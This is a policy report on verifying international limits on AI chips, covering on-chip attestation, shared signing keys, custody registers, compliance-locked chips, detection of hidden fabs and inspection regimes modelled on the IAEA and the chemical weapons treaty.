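The last check is a live attestation. The factory could run one on every chip, and the inspector could use trusted equipment to repeat it on a random sample. The inspector includes a fresh random number in the challenge so the chip can't reuse an old answer. The inspector then checks the chip's signature and certificate, compares its firmware with the approved version, and confirms that debug access is closed.

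Nvidia runs the services that verify its chips' attestations, supply the expected firmware measurements and report revoked certificates. An American regulator might be content to use these services, but a rival state would be relying on an American company to tell it whether American chips were compliant.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could jointly produce the expected measurements by simulating a correct start-up on hardware that protects both sides' secrets. They also point out that firmware takes part in measuring itself, so malicious firmware might hide its own changes. Inspectors may therefore have to take some chips apart and examine the memory that holds the first start-up code.

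### Keys that no single party controls

The keys that sign certificates and firmware are far more valuable than the key in any one chip. Someone who stole the certificate key could create identities for chips that don't exist, and someone who stole the firmware key could sign an update that disabled the mechanism everywhere. Rival states are unlikely to trust each other, or a chip company, with either key.

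*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek et al., 2017) describes a way to avoid having a single keyholder. The design combines several security chips from different suppliers, and the secret stays safe as long as at least one chip is uncompromised, even if nobody knows which one.

To create a shared key, each chip i picks a secret random number xᵢ. It then computes:

Yᵢ = xᵢ × G

G is a public point on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure on which this multiplication is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Each chip sends the others a hash of its Yᵢ, and reveals Yᵢ itself only after it has received all their hashes. The shared public key is the sum of the revealed values:

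Y = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₖ

The matching private key is x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ, but no chip ever holds that total. To sign something, each chip uses its own share, and the results combine into one signature.

The exchange of hashes stops a dishonest chip from choosing its value after seeing the others. Otherwise, the chip could pick a value that made the sum equal a public key for which it already held the private key, and it could then sign alone.

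If each chip has an independent probability p of being compromised, the probability that the group of k chips is secure is:

1 − pᵏ

If each of three chips has a 10 percent chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9 percent. This figure depends heavily on the chips being compromised independently. If two of the three came from the same fab and would always be compromised together, it would fall to 99 percent.

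Mavroudis and colleagues built a prototype with 120 tamper-resistant commercial chips on one board. It added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for decrypting and signing. These were small security chips rather than AI processors, so the design suits the signing device at the packaging house. The United States, China and a third country could each supply one of the device's chips.

All the chips in the group have to take part, which would let any of the three states stop AI chip production by withdrawing. Requiring only two of the three to sign would prevent this, but then two states could act against the third. Ansari rates proposals for several governments to approve training runs "speculative" and finds that they leave similar questions unanswered, including what happens when one government doesn't respond. Joint certification at the factory should be easier, because a delay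 holds up deliveries but doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

Protecting each AI chip's own key this way is harder. Several parties could each send the chip a random number to mix with its own, and nobody could predict the result if at least one number stayed secret. But the chip would hold the finished key, so a hardware Trojan could still leak it. Caliptra already has fuses for adding random data after delivery, which could let the buyer or the verifier help create later keys.

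### Custody from the wafer to the buyer

An activated chip may pass through a packaging house, a server builder, a distributor and a shipping company before it reaches a data centre. At each handover, the sender and the receiver could count the chips, compare the seal numbers and sign the same record. If the counts or seal numbers did not match, the verifier would know which two companies to ask.

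These counts would not reveal that someone had swapped a few chips for faulty ones. If each die has an electronic identifier from wafer test onwards, the receiver can also check that the chips that arrive are the ones that were sent.

OpenTitan's transport lock also makes a die less useful to a thief between the fab and the packaging house, since nobody can put it into normal use without the password. However, the tester writes these passwords into the dies unencrypted, so a dishonest test house could record them. Giving each die its own password would at least keep one leaked password from unlocking a whole shipment. A lock on the root of trust protects an AI chip only if the rest of the processor won't run without the root of trust.

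Shavit proposes that custody should end with an entry in a chip register, which has to be updated after any later sale or damage. Inspectors would test the register by asking to see chips chosen at random. They would check that the serial numbers on the package and stored electronically both match the one they requested, which shows that the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip. They would also look for signs of tampering. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in the data centre could send the chips to a neutral site.

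A serial number is easy to copy, so the register should also include the chip's public key. An inspector could then challenge the chip to prove that it holds the matching private key. If someone extracted that key and put it in another device, two devices in different places might answer as the same chip. The register could flag this, but only if both devices were answering challenges.

Shavit expects data-centre operators to cope with the paperwork, since they buy most AI chips and are used to tracking expensive equipment. Individual buyers could be exempt as long as they held only a small fraction of the total. If a large owner reported that many chips were lost or destroyed beyond recognition, the verifier would investigate.

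Shipping and storage are weak points because a chip in a box has no power and can't answer a challenge. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that location checks based on signal delay reveal little until the chips are deployed. Seals and unannounced warehouse visits have to cover that period. A handover could stay open in the register until the chip answers from its declared destination. If it hasn't answered by an agreed date, an investigation would follow. Private auditors might do some of this work, though the United States has no system for accrediting them for chip exports.

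Parts of the chip industry want similar records for commercial reasons. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) reports a presentation by Prabhu Jayanna of AMD, who called for an unalterable record of every major manufacturing step, backed by cryptographic identities and independent audits. His aims included stopping counterfeits and proving to customers that nobody had altered a chip. However, an entry in an unalterable record can be false when it is first made, and protecting a packaging house's database wouldn't reveal a chip that was never recorded there.

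When a chip is resold, the buyer needs it to accept their own keys for signing software, so that they don't depend on the seller. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes how a chip can do this with approval from the previous owner or the company that created the chip. But the buyer shouldn't also gain control of the governance firmware, so the chip would need separate keys for that firmware and for its other software.

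### Updates and flaws after the sale

A software update can make a correctly activated chip non-compliant. Shavit compares firmware that logs AI training with the firmware Nvidia used to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. In 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model of card. A verifier therefore has to guard against mistakes by the chip's designer as well as evasion by its owner.

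Requiring two signatures on each update, one from the designer and one from the verifier, would help, but it would slow down urgent security fixes unless the verifier kept reviewers on call. For cases where the verifier doesn't trust the designer at all, Baker and colleagues suggest cancelling the designer's firmware key and transferring its authority to the verifier.

If the designer once signed a firmware version without the mechanism, an owner could try to remove the mechanism by reinstalling that version. Chips prevent this by recording the lowest acceptable version in fuses and rejecting anything older. Caliptra lets operators raise that minimum and cancel firmware keys after the chip is in use.

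An owner could also put off installing the compliant firmware until just before an inspection. Shavit's answer is for the chip to attest remotely, well before the inspection, that it has the new version. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to check that the firmware stays in place between inspections:

- An update could remove the option of turning off secure boot, the feature that lets only approved firmware run.
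- A protected counter could record every clock cycle that the chip spent without approved firmware.
- The verifier could demand attestations at random times and allow too little time to swap the firmware back.
- Electricity meters could help show that the chip had been running continuously.

Unlike most flaws in updatable firmware, a flaw in the circuits or in the permanent start-up code can't be fixed, so the verifier may have to choose between replacing the chips and relying on other safeguards. Baker and colleagues warn that replacement could involve millions of expensive chips. Until any replacement, the register would at least show where the affected chips should be.

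### The security record of existing chips

Commercial security features have often failed. Baker and colleagues found several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated features from leading companies. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies.

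The number of reported flaws is an ambiguous measure, because companies that look harder find more. Some products have also become more secure. In the early and mid-2010s, iPhone owners could often bypass secure boot, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update.

Baker and colleagues are more worried about how companies develop AI chips. The hardware-security academics they interviewed said that companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Many interviewees recommended putting security functions in a dedicated part of the chip, which is simpler to protect. Nvidia's processors instead use a component with broader functions. Security can also slow a chip down or delay its release, and most customers are paying for speed.

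Overall, they think the current and next generations of AI chips are unlikely to have robust enough features. They expect that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will contain flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture, though they allow that existing features might be secure enough. Nvidia has extended its feature set since they wrote in July 2025, but that isn't evidence that the features can withstand attacks by a state. Public attempts by independent experts to break the features would provide better evidence, and a mandate could require them before a design is approved.

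### Chips that stop unless they comply

The licence checks described so far depend on time or the amount of computation. Baker and colleagues also discuss "compliance-locked" chips, which would not run work that breaks the rules. In one version, the chip keeps signed records of what it has run and sends them to the verifier. If the verifier finds no violation, it returns a signed confirmation. Without this confirmation, the chip soon loses most of its speed.

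In a more ambitious version, the chip itself would determine whether the work was allowed. This is much harder, because the chip would have to detect a forbidden model even if the owner had disguised it as other data.

The lock is attractive because it would work even in a data centre that inspectors never find. Ansari describes a licensing scheme in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. At that speed, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would do the work of 100 licensed chips.

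But a lock does nothing about chips that don't have it, so Baker and colleagues think it would only partly replace other ways of looking for hidden clusters. The verifier would first have to find the fabs and perhaps the older data centres. A violator might also mix locked and unlocked chips, and use the unlocked ones to process data that the rules forbid. To prevent this, each locked chip could check the others for a valid certificate before working with them.

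The party that sends the confirmations could also shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest a version in which the verifier would see every approval but couldn't block any. The country being checked would approve its own licences using a few designated chips, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. The country would still worry about sabotage of the designated chips, so it could keep spares in secure places.

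This seems much easier for a rival state to accept than a foreign off-switch. But it gives up much of the enforcement, because a state that no longer cared about being caught could approve its own violations.

### Evidence of tampering as the standard

Ansari argues for tamper-evident chips on the grounds that a mechanism only has to make cheating cost companies and other private groups more than complying, and ensure that an attack by a state leaves evidence.

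The argument depends on what different attackers can do. Companies trying to avoid licence costs would mostly look for weak firmware or errors in the licence check, and well-designed secure boot can in principle stop them. Well-funded private groups might extract keys by measuring a chip's power use, or disturb its voltage to make a check fail. States have laboratories that can edit individual circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do that to thousands of chips one at a time.

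The time an attacker needs for each chip matters a great deal. If a laboratory needed a full day per chip, ten laboratories would take 1,000 days to free 10,000 chips. At ten minutes per chip, they could finish in a week of round-the-clock work. Giving every chip its own keys keeps the attacker from doing the hard part once and reusing the result.

Shavit expects most physical attacks to damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if its packaging is designed to show tampering. Baker and colleagues would therefore accept secure boot that is only tamper-evident, provided that random inspections continue after the sale.

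Software attacks are a more serious problem for this standard because they may leave no physical mark, and an attack, once written, can be reused on another chip at almost no cost. Many of the failures that Baker and colleagues collected weren't caused by cutting into a chip. Tamper evidence also wouldn't reveal a back door that was present from the start, which Ansari regards as the more serious threat from states. The verifier would have to find such a back door in the design or at the factory.

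Stolen chips would have to resist the attack itself, since inspectors may never see them again. Ansari describes enclosures that would erase a chip's secrets or permanently disable it if someone broke in, but the engineers proposing them say that reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years. Protection also takes up space on the chip. Petrie allowed 40,000 transistors for each block of his distributed off-switch, and Ansari thinks that is tight once the block includes defences against power measurement and voltage attacks.

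## Detecting fabs that have not been declared

Inspectors could account for every wafer at every declared fab without detecting an undeclared one. A hidden fab could make AI chips with no governance mechanism, and those chips would not appear in any production log or chip register. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres partly because few plants make chips, and a hidden fab would undermine that reasoning.

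Baker suggests that governments look for undeclared fabs by watching for construction with satellites and other remote methods, monitoring what suppliers sell, and inspecting suspicious sites. Satellite images and sales records usually justify only suspicion, so someone has to visit the site to produce evidence that other countries will accept.

### Signs visible from outside

| Sign | Who can see it | How a state might hide it |
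|---|---|---|
| Construction | Anyone who buys satellite images | Use an existing factory or an ordinary fab |
| Power and water use | Utilities, and satellites that detect heat | Build beside a power plant or other heavy industry |
| Lithography machines | Their makers and export authorities | Buy domestic or second-hand machines |
| Spare parts and service | Machine makers and parts dealers | Use grey-market parts and independent engineers |
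| Specialist materials | Chemical and wafer suppliers, customs officials | Order through an ordinary fab |
| Recruitment | Companies that lose staff, intelligence agencies, the staff themselves | Use a cover employer and strict secrecy rules |

**Construction.** *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives monitoring for new fabs its highest readiness rating, which means there is no technical obstacle to it. Monitoring might still miss some fabs. Satellite images can show a large building with gas tanks, cooling equipment and a substation, but a plant for car chips looks much the same as one for AI chips.

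Fabs take a long time to build, which gives foreign agencies more time to detect a secret one. If they had a 30 percent chance of recognising it in each of four years, their overall chance would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. This assumes that the years are independent, but a disguise that works in the first year may well work in the fourth.

**Power and water.** A large leading-edge fab can draw about 100 megawatts and use tens of thousands of tonnes of water a day. That power draw is far above the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably find data centres, though a fab that supplied only one secret cluster could be smaller. Utilities in the suspected country hold the best records of power and water use. Wasil and colleagues, writing about data centres, suggest that foreign governments could obtain grid data through espionage, but note that a violator could hide a site's consumption by building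 the site inside a power plant.

**Materials.** Purchases of light-sensitive coatings for EUV lithography are more revealing than purchases of most wafers, gases and chemicals, because only plants with EUV machines need these coatings in quantity, while ordinary fabs buy most of the other materials too. China is developing its own EUV coatings. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies unveil a swathe of breakthrough chipmaking innovations at tradeshow* describes patents from the company Skyverse for coatings similar to those of JSR, a leading supplier to EUV fabs. Most of the inventors are "undisclosed".

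Even an ambiguous purchase can help reveal an undeclared fab if the buyer has to explain it. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration.

**Recruitment.** China kept a large secret project in Shenzhen from the public until insiders talked, less than a year after the team finished a prototype EUV machine. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, relays a Reuters report from December 2025 that Chinese scientists had finished the prototype early that year with help from former ASML engineers. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the wider programme. Intelligence agencies may have known about the project before the public did.

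Wasil and colleagues propose paying people who report violations. They point to the US securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties resulting from their information. They also suggest regular interviews with staff, because a government could stop workers from contacting a foreign inspectorate. However, inspectors can't interview the staff of a plant they don't know about.

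### Lithography machines old and new

Lithography machines are the most useful purchase to track because every fab needs them and very few companies make them. The world probably has only a few hundred commercial EUV machines, all made by ASML, and China has bought none. According to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, the United States pressed the Netherlands to block a sale in 2019, and export controls have kept the machines out since.

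The older type is the immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machine, which shines light of a longer wavelength through a thin layer of water. ASML shipped 131 of these in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. Probably well over a thousand are in use worldwide, by makers of memory, phone chips and many other products. ASML has an estimated 98.7 percent of the immersion market, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware).

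Immersion machines can make AI chips through multipatterning, which splits the pattern of one dense layer across several exposures. A single exposure can print the features of 28-nanometre chips, and repeated exposures can produce 7-nanometre chips and, in theory, 5-nanometre ones. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds alignment errors, which reduce the number of working dies.

Even so, a hidden fab might need very few machines. Suppose that one immersion machine prints 100 wafers an hour on average, including downtime, and that a 7-nanometre design needs 36 immersion exposures. Over a 720-hour month, the machine could handle:

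100 × 720 ÷ 36 = 2,000 wafers

If each wafer holds 63 dies the size of an H100's and only 20 percent of them work:

2,000 × 63 × 0.2 = about 25,000 working dies a month

These speeds, exposure counts and yields are illustrative, and each chip would do less work than an H100, which uses a newer process. The fab would also need many other machines, a source of memory, a packaging line, and preferably a second immersion machine in case the first broke down. But after the initial wait of about three months, one machine could print enough dies for a 10,000-chip cluster in less than two weeks. A tracking system that failed to account for two immersion machines could therefore miss a serious violation.

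Servicing is another way to track machines after their sale. The lasers and optics in lithography machines wear out, and the machines need regular adjustment to keep each layer aligned with the one below. EUV machines need even more maintenance because they make their light by vaporising droplets of tin, and the debris dirties a mirror that the fab must eventually replace. An agreement could require manufacturers to report the serial number and location of every machine they serviced. If nobody had ordered parts for a machine in months, an inspector could visit to check it.

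Chinese fabs already get around this by using independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running, partly to prepare for tighter American controls. The April 2026 version of the proposed Match Act would ban selling immersion machines to five Chinese companies and servicing the ones they have. James notes that this would affect the machines used to make every advanced chip China produces. The ban might reduce China's output, but it would also make that output harder to track, because it would end the visits that let ASML see where the machines are and whether they are running.

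### China's chips and machines

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes the country's most advanced chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes SMIC's 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines that China stockpiled before export restrictions took effect. SMIC now uses a newer process, N+3, to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. It is also expanding plants in Beijing to make 7- and 14-nanometre chips, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*.

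The number of AI chips these plants make is much less certain, because SMIC doesn't appear to publish its 7-nanometre output. The number of imported machines gives only a loose upper limit. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. If they were all immersion machines making 7-nanometre chips at the rate above, they could handle 360,000 wafers a month. The real figure must be far lower, since many of them print memory or ordinary chips, although the 180 don't include machines that China bought before 2021. To estimate AI-chip output, a foreign government would need to know what each machine was doing.

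In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion lithography machines. According to James, the company plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to fabs for testing. By August, the company had not confirmed the report or shown a machine in public. An earlier Chinese machine on trial at SMIC resembles a model that ASML introduced in 2008.

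CSIS advises caution about announcements of Chinese breakthroughs, and past claims have often failed to hold up. The bin.ua article *Конкурент ASML* reports that in June the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did not expect Chinese immersion machines to be in commercial use until the mid-2030s. That forecast could still prove right, because a fab can spend a long time testing a machine before using it in production.

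Five machines are commercially minor next to ASML's 131, but they matter a great deal for detecting hidden fabs. Twenty machines, ten times as many as in the example above, could print 20,000 wafers a month even at half the assumed speed, and no foreign seller would have a record of where the machines went.

Foreign sellers also know less than they used to about the other equipment in Chinese fabs. Chinese-made machines accounted for 35 percent of these fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier.

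| Equipment | Chinese-made share of Chinese fabs' purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | More than 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% |
| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |

Since the end of 2025, China has required fabs that add capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. Purchase tracking will therefore weaken first for etching and deposition, and last for lithography.

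Governments could respond by tracking parts instead of whole machines. The new Chinese immersion machines still depend on critical components from Japan, so the Japanese government could ask the suppliers who is buying them and how many. But components are smaller than machines, easier to resell and more likely to have other uses. The sales records would also become less useful as Chinese suppliers replaced the Japanese ones.

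The prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but has not made a working chip. Jacobs reports that the team took parts from older machines made by ASML, Nikon and Canon, some of them bought at online auctions. A register of lithography machines would therefore have to include scrapped ones and, ideally, their most important parts.

The official target is to make chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. One research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. In October 2026, Landau Flint publicly showed a different light source in Shanghai. Its staff said series production was three to five years away, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой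 литографии* (2026).

A light source is only one part of an EUV machine. ASML relies on more than 5,000 subcontractors and took nearly two decades to get from its own prototype to commercially viable EUV, according to *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative* (Tom's Hardware). China may move faster because it knows the method works and has hired people who have used it. Even so, a large Chinese fab with domestic EUV machines seems unlikely before the 2030s. But a hidden fab could use immersion machines instead, so governments can't wait until then to start looking.

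### Fabs that operate openly but refuse inspection

Most of China's work on advanced chips isn't secret. Governments know about SMIC's main plants, and Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, told foreign journalists that China was developing an EUV machine (iXBT, *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*, 2026). If China stayed out of an agreement, inspectors would know where its fabs were but have no right to enter them.

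A country outside the agreement has not promised to let inspectors into its fabs. Other governments can monitor a fab's growth by satellite and estimate its output from its purchases, but they would have to assume that its chips lack the required mechanism. They could refuse to sell it machines, keep its chips out of their own data centres, or offer the country better chips in return for joining. Until the country joined, the fab's output would add to the stock of uncontrolled chips already in use.

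A chip agreement could treat a member as non-compliant for as long as it kept inspectors out of a suspect plant. The IAEA applies a similar principle. It can report a state to the UN Security Council if it is unable to verify that the state is complying, without having to prove that the state has diverted nuclear material, and it has reported a state for rejecting a special inspection. In practice, it seems to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

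A state might also agree to close a fab without letting anyone inside. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates this as technically ready, because satellite images and electricity monitoring can show that a plant has stopped. But they can't show that a working plant has switched from AI chips to phone processors.

A secret production line inside an ordinary fab may be the hardest to detect. The immersion machines that print 28-nanometre car chips can also print 7-nanometre AI chips with more exposures. A state could add the line to an existing plant with little new construction and order supplies under the plant's name. If an agreement covered only leading-edge fabs, inspectors might never visit the plant. It would be safer to require states to declare every plant with immersion machines and let inspectors occasionally check that the masks and exposure logs match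 the plant's declared products. This would mean overseeing many more plants than the few that openly make leading-edge chips.

### Inspecting a suspicious site

The IAEA's strongest inspection powers come from the Additional Protocol, which it developed in the 1990s to supplement a state's basic safeguards agreement. It lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location in the state with 24 hours' notice. The notice period is two hours or less for inspections of declared sites that the basic agreement already authorised.

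A day's notice would be too short to remove a fab's machines, but long enough to take away the masks, hide the unfinished wafers and delete the logs. Inspectors would probably still find the fab, but they might not be able to prove what it had been making. Shorter notice would therefore be most useful when a government claimed that a suspect plant made only ordinary chips.

The Additional Protocol's rules on inspection methods would also need to change. At a location that a state hasn't declared, IAEA inspectors start by taking samples, often by wiping surfaces to pick up particles of nuclear material. They can use other methods, including looking around, only if the samples don't settle the question. Chip production leaves no such trace, as Baker observes, so inspectors would have to be allowed to enter and look around from the start. A government would be more reluctant to allow this, especially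 at a plant with military or commercial secrets.

The agreement would also have to specify who can order an inspection. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which isn't yet in force, at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve one. Such a vote could easily fail in a body split between allies of the United States and allies of China. Several treaties between Washington and Moscow instead gave each side a fixed quota of 10 to 28 inspections a year, although only at declared sites. A similar quota for undeclared sites would let each side act on its own suspicions without a vote, and the limit would discourage frivolous demands.

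### How the IAEA learned of secret sites

The IAEA's basic safeguards agreements concentrate on declared nuclear plants. Under these agreements, the IAEA missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. It also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. No state is known to have diverted a significant quantity of material from a declared plant, so strict inspections of declared plants may have encouraged cheats to build secret ones. Strict inspections of declared fabs could have the same effect.

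According to experts whom Baker cites, the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants. They also thought a self-contained nuclear fuel cycle would be too difficult for most states to build. Governments that count on China being unable to build its own lithography machines are making a similar assumption.

Intelligence agencies found most of the secret nuclear plants. Baker identified four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The IAEA's ordinary procedures were not the main source of information in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of the facilities mainly or entirely through tips from intelligence agencies. Iran declared one plant itself, but reportedly only after discovering that Western agencies knew about it. In Iraq, inspectors had special powers from the UN Security Council after the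 1991 Gulf War.

However, early ordinary inspections in North Korea did show that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Inspections at declared fabs might likewise reveal missing blank wafers or orders for parts that fit none of the fab's machines.

Even with a tip, the IAEA could do little under the basic agreements, because governments accepted special inspections only when there was already credible evidence of a violation. After Israel bombed a building in Syria that had probably housed a reactor, the IAEA did not carry out a special inspection. The agency took several years to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

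The Additional Protocol was a response to Iraq, which had come close to making nuclear weapons. As of 2023, Baker knew of no major failure under it, but also knew of almost no state that had pursued nuclear weapons while bound by it. The exception was Iran, where inspectors confirmed undeclared activities but couldn't establish the details. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities. A chip inspectorate would also have to operate with many questions unresolved.

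### How far the nuclear lessons apply

States would have good reason to include inspections of undeclared sites in an AI chip agreement from the start, because the IAEA gained stronger powers only after Iraq's programme had shown how weak the old ones were. Baker warns that states may be less willing to accept costly verification for AI, because some of its risks are still more speculative than those of nuclear weapons. If states at first restrict where inspectors can go, the original agreement could still include a procedure for expanding access.

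The inspectorate would also depend on intelligence agencies, and nobody could force them to help. The agencies would have to divide their attention between fabs, missiles and nuclear sites. An agency might withhold a tip to protect a source, or pass on forged documents to embarrass a rival. Inspectors could check a tip by visiting the site, which is why Baker thinks IAEA investigations carry more international weight than accusations from a single government.

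In some ways, a hidden fab is easier to find than a hidden nuclear plant. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. A fab has to make thousands of chips before they are useful for training a large model, so it needs to run for months, and its most important machines have come from a handful of companies. But a fab leaves no radioactive particles, and many ordinary plants look like one and buy the same supplies.

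The concentrated supply of machines is the advantage most likely to fade. ASML should still know where it installed most of the immersion machines now in China, so inspectors could compile a fairly complete register today if ASML and the Dutch government cooperated. Once Chinese companies make 20 or more a year, an accurate register would also require cooperation from the Chinese government, which might itself be hiding the fab.

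## Protecting trade secrets, limiting cost and choosing the inspectors

An inspector who can walk through a fab, read its logs and take dies away will learn a lot about how companies make the most advanced chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that this may make mutual verification of leading-edge chipmaking politically infeasible. TSMC and Nvidia owe part of their lead to trade secrets, and their home governments would treat a leak as a threat to the economy and possibly to national security. Harack and colleagues expect strong resistance unless somebody finds a way to inspect a fab without exposing its secrets.

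*Limitations of auditability in production processes*, from CEZAMAT, a research centre at Warsaw University of Technology, also raises the question of who would let outsiders onto a production line. Fabs already let in engineers from ASML and other equipment makers, who work there regularly. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to track chips by having employees watch a production run and follow the chips to their destination. But a fab can sue a supplier or stop working with a customer, whereas it has no such leverage over a foreign government's inspectors.

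### What a fab and its customers could lose

A process recipe lists the settings, such as temperature, gas flow and timing, for each of the hundreds of steps in making a chip. Inspectors don't need recipes to count wafers or check masks, but the settings appear on machine screens and in the logs that inspectors would use to trace a wafer carrier. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process. One of them had left TSMC for an equipment supplier, so even staff from a friendly company can be a risk.

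A fab also holds its customers' secrets. It has the layouts of unannounced chips, and its wafer starts show how many of each chip a customer expects to sell. Because a wafer takes about three months to finish, an inspector would know this well before competitors or investors did.

Inspectors could also harm production by accident. People shed particles, and a single particle can ruin a die. Suppose that a careless inspection added 0.01 defects per square centimetre to all 30,000 wafers in process at a fab that starts 10,000 a month. By the simple yield formula, the share of H100-sized dies that work would fall from 48 to 44 percent:

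30,000 wafers × 63 dies × 3.8% = about 72,000 lost dies

That is a worst case, because wafers spend most of their time in sealed carriers. Contamination can still be expensive. TSMC estimated that a bad batch of light-sensitive coating in early 2019 would cut that quarter's revenue by about $550 million, though it expected to make up the sales later. An inspector's instrument could also spread malicious software. In August 2018, a virus disrupted several TSMC plants after staff connected a newly installed machine to the network.

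| What is at risk | Possible safeguard | What inspectors give up |
|---|---|---|
| Process recipes | Agreed routes, covered screens, logs without machine settings | Evidence hidden in the settings |
| Yield | A sealed counter that reports only pass or fail | The ability to study unusual results |
| Customer volumes | Code names for products, with separate teams for masks and wafer counts | An overall view of the fab |
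| Unreleased designs | An inspection room with no outgoing data | Copies to study later |
| Clean production | Cameras, and fab staff who handle wafers under supervision | Direct handling of wafers |

Each safeguard also gives a dishonest fab a way to hide things. If the fab uses software to remove machine settings from its logs, that software could also remove the entries for an undeclared wafer. Inspectors would have to review the software and prevent changes to the version they approve.

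Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. Harack and colleagues propose a stricter version for checking AI models and code, in a building that both sides have inspected. Human assessors could study the secret material but send out only a yes or no to each question. The signal could be as simple as a flag visible from outside the site. For a fab, the room could hold the approved layout, the mask data and some dies that inspectors had chosen, and the assessors would report only whether all three matched.

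Assessors will remember what they see during an inspection, even if operators wipe the computers afterwards. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest banning assessors from working for any government or major AI company for several years. The obvious equivalent for fabs is a ban on working for other chipmakers. Such a ban would make recruitment hard, because only a few companies employ people with leading-edge experience, and those people might expect to work for one of them again.

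The software that analyses microscope images can leak designs too, because laboratories train it on pictures of real chips. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) tests federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own images and sends out only its corrections to the model. The paper reports that this improved the model, but that an attack on the corrections could still reconstruct sensitive data.

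*Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) describes another approach, in which software uses a few real images to generate artificial ones that look like microscope images but heavily distort the circuit. A model trained only on the artificial images outlined features in real ones better than a model trained on the few real images. The developers consider this model safe to share with untrusted laboratories. A company with valuable designs would probably want independent experts to attack it first, as researchers did with federated learning.

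### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the closest precedent for inspecting commercial plants that have trade secrets. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared chemical plants. A member state can also request a "challenge inspection" of almost any site in another member's territory. The host may then use "managed access", limiting what inspectors see while making every reasonable effort to address their concerns in other ways.

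Under the convention, the host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit chemical tests to showing whether a relevant substance is present, or let inspectors choose a random share of the buildings to visit rather than all of them. The treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows only specially designated inspectors to carry out challenge inspections.

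A fab could adapt most of these methods. It could turn off screens along the inspectors' route and let them pick ten machines at random from a hundred. If one of those machines contained a secret new part, the fab could cover it and provide a wafer count from a sealed camera instead. But the chemical test has no good equivalent. That test only shows whether a banned substance is present. In a fab, the same machine can print both AI chips and phone processors, so inspectors have to see which masks it uses.

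Much of an inspection can be settled before the inspector reaches the plant. Australia's implementing law, published by the Federal Register of Legislation (1994), has sections on managed access and on "facility agreements", which set the terms for inspecting a particular site. It also makes interfering with monitoring equipment an offence. A similar agreement for each fab could set routes, instruments and clean-room rules, so that nobody argues about them while evidence disappears.

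According to guidance from India's National Authority CWC, a plant has up to three hours after inspectors arrive to brief them on safety, restricted areas and confidentiality. Inspectors can then ask questions and examine records. They have the same legal immunities as diplomats. This would worry a chip company, because a court couldn't easily punish an inspector who sold a manufacturing recipe unless the inspectorate waived the immunity.

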